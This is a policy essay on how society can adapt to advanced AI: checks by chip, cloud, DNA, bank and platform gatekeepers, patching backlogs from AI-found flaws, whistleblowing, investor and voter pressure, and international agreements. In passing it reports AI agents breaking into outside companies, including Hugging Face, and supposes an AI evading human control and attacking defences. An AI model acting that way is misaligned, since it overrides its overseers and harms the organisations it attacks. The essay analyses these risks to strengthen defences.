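
*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, cites road safety as an encouraging precedent, since deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits and drink-driving campaigns helped, but so did seat belts and airbags, which manufacturers had to build into cars, so the precedent supports asking more of AI laboratories as well as of everyone else.

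Researchers have since tried to measure resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposed indicators for whole countries, such as how quickly organisations install security patches and how large medical stockpiles are. A trial on Australia found several gaps but could not establish whether the country was resilient enough, because there was no baseline.

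*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapted the method to companies that offer AI agents. Its 16 indicators include whether customers can halt an agent quickly and whether the company repairs harm that its agents cause. The researchers tried the indicators on 21 public Microsoft documents. Microsoft disclosed most where safety also helps to sell products, such as security software, and least about firm limits, emergency shutdown, incidents and repairing harm to others. The trial covered only Microsoft's published statements, so the company may do more or less than it discloses.

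### Six checkpoints

Someone who wants to misuse AI usually also needs other things, most of which come from companies that can check something about the buyer or the purchase.

| | What it can check | Who is missed | Law in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip makers** | Buyer, quantity, destination | Later owners, and anyone who rents | US export controls on the most advanced chips |
| **Cloud companies** | Who pays, how much computing they use | Small users, owners of private machines | US rules aimed at foreign customers, mainly Chinese ones |
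| **Makers of synthetic DNA** | Customer and ordered sequence | Customers of suppliers that don't screen | US policy for federally funded research |
| **Software makers and maintainers** | Whether a reported flaw is real | Abandoned programs, users who don't install patches | EU duty to report flaws under attack |
| **Banks** | Account holder, unusual payments | Payments outside regulated institutions, attackers who don't want money | Identity checks and reports of suspicious payments in the US and EU |
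| **Online platforms** | Accounts, patterns of posting, reported content | Private messages, fakes that nobody reports | EU risk assessments for the largest platforms; 48-hour removal of reported intimate images in the US |

Checks on chip and cloud customers work best against very large projects, because few customers could train a frontier model unnoticed. But a gang that runs a published model needs only a few rented machines, and its account looks like any small firm's. Nouri (2025) writes in *To defend against malicious AI* that the US government requires cloud companies to flag foreign customers who train large models. This appears to describe a rule that the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024 but not finalized. Even if finalized, the rule would have missed a gang in the United States, because it covered only foreign customers.

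Banks have the oldest duties. Since October 2024, British banks have also generally had to repay up to £85,000 to customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the fraudster's bank has a reason to find out who he is. American law mainly protects customers against payments they never authorised. AI can help banks detect fraud. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a bank that used Claude Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an intruder took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

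Platforms have a harder job because they must judge content. In the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) concludes that nobody can reliably detect much of the harmful material that AI produces. He suggests helping honest publishers prove where their material came from. This would let readers check the origin of a newspaper's photograph, but it would do little for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake intimate image of her, because she needs the platform to remove it quickly.

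### Are flaws repaired as fast as AI finds them?

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, when it judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. About 50 organisations received the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The project combines restriction with defence, since Anthropic limited access to the model to give defenders time for repairs.

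Repairs to open-source software are falling behind reports of flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* shows that by May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, the updated dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 known patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

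The true backlog of reported flaws is probably somewhat smaller. Maintainers have had little time to deal with the latest reports, Anthropic may miss patches released quietly, and 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check, so some describe no real flaw. But many more reports may follow, because Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. The firms confirmed 94% of those as real, and Anthropic has not had the capacity to report them all.

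A less favourable count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which puts the number of fixes at 217 and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the difference to Anthropic's public ledger. It marks 217 entries as fixed, while the figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. (VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so neither is a neutral judge.)

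VulnCheck is more persuasive about the burden on maintainers. The team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the others were harmless, because Anthropic usually withholds the details for weeks so maintainers can release a patch first.

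Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model. Large American banks also rushed to fix flaws and passed findings on to smaller banks, according to Quartz (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners verified at least 129,000 flaws in all between April and July. Cornelißen points out that outsiders cannot see what partners patch in their own products, and Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects to having to take Anthropic's figures on trust. AI clearly finds flaws faster than volunteers repair them, but well-staffed companies may be keeping up.

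A patch protects users only once they install it, and the first attack now tends to come within hours of a flaw's disclosure. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, but this excludes nearly all the flaws Glasswing has found. From December 2027, the act will also require manufacturers to deal with flaws in the open-source components of their products and to share any fix they write with the maintainers.

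### One DNA supplier that does not screen

Somebody has to make the pathogen before a model's advice can lead to an outbreak. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence looks dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

Until recently, American suppliers of synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily. On November 5, 2026, the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, gives these details and quotes experts who welcomed the policy but found gaps. The policy does not bind researchers who use private money, it does not apply outside the United States, and the standards institute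 NIST must implement it without corresponding funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close the first gap with a text that already exists.

In a hypothetical market of ten equal suppliers, nine screen orders and each catches 90% of the dangerous ones it receives, while the tenth doesn't screen. A criminal who picked a supplier at random would succeed 19% of the time. If he knew which one didn't screen, he would succeed every time, and the other nine would have spent money on screening without stopping him.

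*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 target of over 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, with 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also aims to keep criminals unsure which suppliers are weak. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, a criminal who picked a supplier at random would still succeed 28% of the time. Official approval of suppliers also makes it harder to keep criminals unsure, because a list that helps honest researchers decide where to buy also suggests which suppliers may not screen. It would be safer to aim for every supplier to screen.

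Financial incentives may achieve part of this. If screening costs a supplier $300,000 a year and federally funded laboratories provide $4 million of its sales, it will screen to keep them. It can then screen its other customers at little extra cost. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. But a foreign supplier with no American customers lacks this incentive and may even attract buyers who dislike the delay, so only its own government can make it screen.

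Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

### What resilience costs

Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* why such money is scarce. In Simons and colleagues' summary, the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each party invests too little. Suppose repairing a free program costs $100,000 and saves each of 10,000 companies $100. The repair is worth ten times its cost, but no company would pay for it alone.

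In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Anthropic had earlier contributed $4 million, according to SecurityWeek. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI data centres, which is about 10,000 times Anthropic's two contributions combined.

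The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since businesses and governments already spend heavily on ordinary computer security and public health, which also protect against harms from AI. Nobody appears to publish a total for spending on resilience to AI. By contrast, Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

A better test is the cost of the unfinished work. If each of the 4,458 unpatched flaws took an engineer a week, at $5,000, fixing them all would cost about $22 million. If all 37,966 candidates were real, the cost would rise to about $190 million, which the four companies spent on capital projects in about four hours. The $35 million is more than the lower estimate, but it consists of credits for using Claude. A maintainer can use credits to draft patches but not to hire a colleague to review them, and The Hacker News notes that AI-written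 patches can introduce new flaws. Even with cash, clearing the backlog would take time because new engineers first have to learn the code.

### Whether downstream protection is enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can inspect the links and the sender. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which leaves time to adapt. They worry that keeping powerful models in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Rescorla likewise thinks that nobody can stop skilled users from misusing models, so policy has to deal with the consequences.

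Critics reply that some harms leave no time for this. The international target for developing a vaccine against a new disease is 100 days. If infections doubled every five days unchecked, they would multiply a millionfold in that time. Stockpiles and protective equipment would help from the first day, but only if someone had paid for them beforehand. An AI system that evaded human control could be worse, because it might attack the defences. Bernardi and colleagues list removing harmful AI systems from power as one remedy for loss of control, but this assumes that people would still be able to remove them.

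Much of the disagreement is about how many failures are tolerable. Suppose criminals would make 100 serious attempts a year. If laboratories' restrictions alone prevented 80 of them, 20 would succeed. If downstream defences alone stopped 95% of attempts, five would succeed, and with both measures only one would. For bank fraud, five successes a year would be a very good result, and preventing four more might not be worth restrictions that inconvenienced millions of honest users. For attacks that could each kill a million people, even one success a year would be intolerable.

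The evidence from 2026 fits the downstream view better for ordinary misuse than for extreme cases. Hugging Face itself discovered the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but only after tens of thousands of automated actions. Rescorla judges that AI currently favours attackers in software and may for some time. If he is right, the case for delaying dangerous releases is strongest now, while defenders are catching up. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, and recommend that laboratories release models in stages to give others time to prepare.

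### Surveillance and unequal burdens

Every checkpoint requires a company to watch its customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, ten of them criminals, and its software flags nine of the ten along with 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent customers, or over 1,100 for each criminal flagged. Having staff read all these customers' files would do a lot of harm to privacy for little benefit. A more reasonable policy is to verify the identity of the few customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, and to read nobody's data without a court order. This policy would miss small-scale criminals, so exposed organisations would still need their own defences.

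The other objection is that adaptation leaves the work to people who gain little from AI. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and pass responsibility to those who must adjust to it. Glasswing has already shifted some of the responsibility in this way. Anthropic gains publicity and a better product from each flaw it finds, while unpaid maintainers check the reports in their own time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Ignoring the flaws would be worse, because criminals will soon have similar models, but the burden does not have to fall on maintainers. Nouri similarly argues that small utilities, schools and local governments need tested tools and public support to defend themselves.

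### What to ask of gatekeepers and public funders

From July 2027, chip makers and cloud companies should verify the legal owner behind any purchase or account large enough to train a frontier model. Each year, outside testers should try 100 times to get past each company's checks with false papers, and publish the results. A company that is fooled more than five times should lose its government contracts until it passes. Cloud companies should keep staff on call who can suspend an account within an hour of a court order.

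Congress should require everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, in the United States to screen all customers and orders, regardless of who pays. NIST should send suppliers unannounced test orders. If a supplier catches fewer than 90% of them, NIST should bar it from the American market until it improves. NIST should publish the average result but keep details of individual failures confidential.

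Companies that sell products containing open-source code should repair serious flaws in that code within 30 days of a confirmed report. The EU could add this deadline to the Cyber Resilience Act and fine companies that miss it. Laboratories that scan other people's software should send no more reports than the maintainers agree to handle, and each report should include proof of the flaw and a proposed patch. The laboratories should also publish, every quarter, the number of serious flaws still unpatched.

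Congress should adopt Britain's rule on repaying fraud victims, including its split of the cost between the sending and receiving banks, and have regulators publish each bank's fraud losses. The Federal Trade Commission should check a random sample of removal requests each quarter and fine any platform that misses the 48-hour limit in more than 2% of cases.

Public funders need a steady income that does not depend on donations from laboratories. A levy of 0.1% on the largest companies' capital spending on AI would raise up to $400 million a year at 2025 spending levels. A laboratory whose count of unpatched flaws grew for two consecutive quarters should pay double. The money should go first to open-source maintainers, small hospitals and utilities, and then to vaccines and protective equipment. Each year, auditors should test whether a random sample of funded hospitals can restore their records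 from backups within a day. If fewer than 90% can after two years, Congress should give the programme to another agency.

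## Civil society, workers, investors and voters

Legislators have little reason to fund hospital backups or raise fines on AI laboratories unless somebody pressures them. People with no formal authority can pressure them by revealing information, refusing to work, withholding money or business, and voting.

### Employees who speak out

A warning changes what a laboratory does only if an employee notices a danger and tells someone who can check the claim and penalize the laboratory for ignoring it. Most attempts probably fail at the start, because the employee bears the risk of speaking up while strangers get the benefit. Suppose an engineer would lose $3 million in pay and shares if she were fired, and sees a 30% chance of that if she reports a fault. Her expected loss from reporting is $900,000, and it is still $450,000 if a court would compensate her fully half the time.

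In June 2024, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter saying that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. They also argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

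California's SB 53 has partly filled that gap since January 2026. If an employee who works on serious safety risks tells the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the laboratory may not punish them, even if it has broken no law. The law does not protect contractors, engineers who do other work, or anyone who goes to a journalist. The 2024 letter may have helped to produce this protection, but the governor's expert group also recommended protecting whistleblowers, and a bill he vetoed in 2024 had already included some protection.

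Public criticism more clearly changed the agreements that departing employees had to sign. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made former staff promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their shares. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a post critical of Anthropic, reports that Anthropic had used similar clauses and gave them up only after the criticism of OpenAI. Publicity is the most likely cause of OpenAI's reversal because it happened so quickly. But the clauses were also legally doubtful, and dropping them was a small concession compared with delaying a model.

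Campaign groups can also publish information that they gather from outside the companies. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Meta fourth, up from sixth, and xAI seventh, down from fourth. A bad grade harms a company only if a customer, investor or legislator acts on it.

### Workers who refuse

Workers can force a change if they stop work together and their employer can't replace them quickly. They usually fail because too few of them join. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. A laboratory can replace one researcher, or even ten, so a resignation like his is unlikely to force a change on its own.

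In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The company could not have replaced nearly all its staff, and Altman was back within five days. The threat may not have been decisive, because investors were pressing for the same outcome. Many employees also owned shares that might have lost most of their value if he had not returned. The episode is still the best evidence that staff can overpower the people who formally run a laboratory, but it is not encouraging for safety, because the board they defeated was supposed to oversee the company.

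In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and promised not to build AI for weapons. The contract was small, which made it easier to give up. Google dropped the promise in 2025. In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that both companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had refused.

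The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28, 2026 was larger but posed no threat to employers. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They asked the US government to help create the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but none promised to stop work if the government refused. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

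OpenAI paused some training the following month, but the letter is only one possible reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, and that OpenAI admitted a week before the letter that its agents had broken into outside companies. The letter may be most valuable as evidence, because legislators can no longer dismiss slowing down as something only outsiders want.

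Union contracts are easier to enforce than letters. In 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers struck for 148 days. Their new contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI. It also barred studios from treating AI-written text as source material, which could have reduced writers' pay and credit. Studios had to tell writers when material they were given came from AI. If a studio breaks these terms, the union can take it to arbitration. But pay was a larger issue in the strike, and actors were striking at the same time. The studios also may not have given up much, because AI wrote poor scripts in 2023.

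AI may weaken employees' leverage over laboratories. Axios reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. If models can keep a laboratory running for six months without most of its engineers, a strike by those engineers will threaten it much less than the OpenAI revolt did. Employees who want binding safety commitments should probably ask for them soon.

### Investors and customers

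Investors can hurt a company by refusing to give it new money, if no one else provides it. Selling existing shares does less, since they pass to another owner. Critics therefore had their best opportunity when Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in November 2026.

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked Anthropic in October to pause its IPO until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He oversees pension funds with $330 billion in assets, but the city's stake in Anthropic was under $10 million, according to the Chinese news report *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO* from 华尔街见闻. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Morgan Stanley to postpone the IPO and later urged prospective buyers to be cautious.

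The sale went ahead on November 19. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it raised over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest ever. New York's stake was less than 1/150,000 of the company. Even if Levine had planned to buy $1 billion of shares and then refused, he would have withheld only about 1.2% of what Anthropic raised.

His letter also did not obviously change how Anthropic is run. The day before he announced it, the company had given METR's evaluators access similar to that of employees. 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026), another Chinese report, links that step to the chief executive's September proposal for outside auditors.

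Buying Anthropic shares gives investors less control than usual. A separate trust, whose five members have no financial interest in the company, holds a special class of shares and can elect most of the board. This can protect a cautious decision from shareholders who want quick profits, but it also limits shareholders who want more caution. Anthropic had also prepared to give its founders shares with extra votes. In November, New York's comptroller, Levine, warned that the company's share offering was weakening shareholders' rights, according to the Emirati newspaper البيان (*المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»*, 2026).

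Investors did obtain information, because a company that misleads them in an offering can face expensive lawsuits. Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing considers harm to others only where it might cost shareholders money. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Delaware law requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report regularly on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti wants it to publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering the harms to those people.

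Customers face a similar problem of scale, which is why hospitals would have more influence if they bought together.

### The elections of November 2026

Voters have the most power of these groups, but their influence takes the longest to affect a laboratory. They must elect legislators who care about the issue, the legislators must pass a law, and an agency must then enforce it. AI companies and their critics both tried to influence elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

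Totals for AI-related election spending vary with what each tracker counts. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that industry groups spent $27.9 million and groups that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a total of $79 million across 68 races. The $250 million in the title of *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes spending by cryptocurrency companies.

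| | Main backers | Aim | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president and his wife | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| **Public First** | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier laboratories | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
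| **Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together** | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, which may explain much of the apparent success for regulation. All four of the Public First Democrats whom Gage lists won, and four of its five Republicans lost, which is roughly what would have happened if the money had made no difference. Gage credits the last two groups with eleven successes out of eleven. Both opposed the same Ohio senator, so they had ten distinct targets, nine of whom were Republicans. A swing towards the Democrats cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

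In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same of other issues, such as the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

The ballot measures are stronger evidence, because voters answered a direct question. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. But most of these voters were probably thinking about electricity bills, water and noise. Keeping a data centre out of one town does not make any model safer, and the developer may build in the next county.

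The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). But the $8.1 million spent against him might discourage other state legislators from writing similar bills.

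*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White thinks donors to safe candidates want to buy or reward loyalty. If so, the spending could matter after the election even though it did not decide the race.

Winning an election does not guarantee a law either. Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that blocks most bills. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 senators and 29 representatives from other parties.

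Public pressure has worked best when it only had to block a measure. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after children's groups, unions and many state officials had objected. The officials also wanted to protect their own powers, and a compromise between two Republican senators had just collapsed, so public opinion was not the only cause. Trump later issued an executive order with much the same aim as the moratorium. Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, calls the order a challenge to the will of voters in both Republican and Democratic states.

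### What the groups ask for

Many groups agree that companies should not judge their own safety, but their public demands differ in how much a government could act on.

| | Who should act | What they should do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civil society groups, 2023** | Governments | Enforce existing laws, require independent tests, provide redress and penalties | Deadlines and the size of penalties |
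| **Statement on Superintelligence, 2025** | Nobody by name | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Who measures agreement and enforces the ban |
| **Statement on Anthropic, 2026** | Its readers | "Reject" the company's attempt to amass power | What rejecting it involves |

Groups such as the AI Now Institute signed CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) after a British summit on AI safety. They wrote that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that many of the ethical principles are already known, and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

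Groups worried about present harms and those worried about catastrophe want many of the same tools. The Center for AI Safety is mainly concerned with catastrophe, but its political arm co-sponsored the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have required safety tests and outside audits. The 2023 signatories also wanted independent testing and legal liability.

Civil society groups disagree about which AI harms to prioritize. An agency with 40 testers could spend a year testing whether models help people make biological weapons or whether hospital assistants invent drug doses, but it could not do both thoroughly. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that Anthropic's safety policies have always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to ordinary chatbot errors. The 2023 signatories warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the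 main experts on risk would concentrate its power further. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute among groups focused on catastrophe over whether to persuade developers to stop or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead.

The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it the day before the share sale. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety says the company's safety branding does not match its conduct. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the more specific charges, including that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. The charge of racing is well founded. The claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is less fair, because the company announced and explained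 the change.

The coalition is broad enough to include Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They could agree on a target but probably not on a remedy, because no law could satisfy both. The statement appeared too late for a pension fund to reconsider its plans.

### Should outsiders have this influence?

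Experts have no special authority over how much risk a society should accept in return for faster medical research, or over who should bear it. Critics of public pressure are right that ordinary people can't judge some technical questions, such as whether a test for deception is reliable, but people who have time to listen to specialists can handle difficult subjects. Ireland gave 99 randomly chosen citizens several months to consider its abortion law, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters supported a change similar to the one those citizens had recommended. Abortion is more a question of values than of engineering, so this example supports giving citizens a say over acceptable risk but not over how to test a model.

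The loudest groups may also be unrepresentative. The 2023 signatories admitted that they offered "the perspectives of a limited few", since organisers had invited only a small part of civil society. Their general position is still close to public opinion. The Council on Foreign Relations cites polling in which 26% of American voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. That does not show support for any particular demand, since someone who dislikes a nearby data centre may have no opinion about superintelligence.

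The objection about donors is harder to answer. Leading the Future's money comes largely from people with a stake in OpenAI, while Anthropic has given $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First. According to Sledge, Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, but a donation for advertising or research can free up other money for campaigns. So voters who thought they were choosing between the industry and its critics were partly choosing between the preferences of two laboratories. Bot Mutiny also cites a finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, an arrangement that a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

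The best reply is that donors achieved less with their money than they hoped. Bores lost although nearly twice as much was spent for him as against him, and Stan reports that even Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Workers and unions can also pay for their own campaigns, as groups such as Guardrails Alliance show. Neither point justifies keeping donors secret, since voters can't allow for a donor's interest if they don't know who the donor is.

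### What these groups need from others

California should extend its whistleblower protection to everyone who works for a large laboratory, including contractors, and to reports of any serious danger to the public. The attorney general should have technical staff who answer each report within ten days, and should publish the number of reports and their outcomes every year. A laboratory that retaliates should pay three times what the employee lost. The engineer in the earlier example would no longer expect to lose money by reporting, even with only a 50% chance of winning in court.

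Employers should give workers and their unions 90 days' notice before introducing AI that will replace jobs, along with the results of any tests of the system. An employer that gives less should owe each displaced worker wages for the missing days. American law already requires similar payments when large employers close a plant without 60 days' notice.

Delaware should require public benefit corporations that train frontier models to publish Chakravorti's statement every year, with figures for known injuries, break-ins and complaints, and have an outside auditor check it. It should bar any company that misses the deadline from selling new shares until the company complies.

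Congress should require super PACs to name the original source of any donation above $100,000 within 48 hours, even if it passed through a company or a non-profit. A super PAC that cannot trace the money should have to return it, and one that spends it anyway should pay a fine of twice the amount.

Agencies that set limits on AI risk should give the public a formal role. Before adopting a major rule, an agency should convene 100 randomly chosen residents, pay them for their time, and let laboratories and their critics present evidence to them. It should publish the panel's advice and answer each recommendation within 60 days. If it does not, a court should be able to suspend the rule until it does.

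## Agreements between states

A country could adopt every measure proposed so far and still suffer an attack by a foreign gang using a model trained in a third country. Supporters of international agreements also argue that strict national rules may drive developers away and that each government fears falling behind if it acts alone. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

### What crosses borders

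Harm from AI crosses borders easily. Anyone with an internet connection can download GLM-5.3 or another Chinese open-weight model, whatever rules apply to American and European laboratories. After attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November, Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Researchers also move between countries, and a government can hardly stop them from using what they remember.

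Strict rules are less likely to drive the leading laboratories abroad, because few places have enough machines for them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together. AI computing is even more concentrated. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites estimates that the United States has about 70% of it and China about 15%. A small developer could move much more easily than a leading laboratory, which would probably have to keep renting American machines if it left California to avoid the state's rules. The laboratory would also still have to obey European law to sell in Europe.

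The fear of falling behind affects governments whether or not it is justified. They are in much the same position as the two competing laboratories in the earlier game, except that no higher authority can penalise a state for rushing.

The United States' lead in computing hardware could give it room for some caution. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Yew and Wen (2026) note in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's rapid growth in electricity supply could narrow the gap, but more electricity cannot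 make up for a shortage of chips.

The American lead over China in AI models is much smaller than the lead in hardware. If Chinese laboratories are six months behind, a 90-day delay would use up half the lead, and a delay before every new generation could soon use up the rest. Fear of losing the lead is therefore a fairly good reason to want China to accept the same safety rules, though it is a poor reason to reject all such rules.

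### Four kinds of agreement

States can cooperate in ways that differ greatly in how much they must find out about each other.

| | Example | What states must verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principles** | A declaration that humans must stay in control of AI | Almost nothing |
| **Mutual recognition of tests** | Canada accepts a British test of a new model | That the other country's testers are competent and independent |
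| **Export controls** | Several states refuse to sell advanced chips to the same buyers | Where the chips go and who uses them |
| **Binding limits** | No training run above a set size without agreed safeguards | What each data centre computes, and whether there are secret ones |

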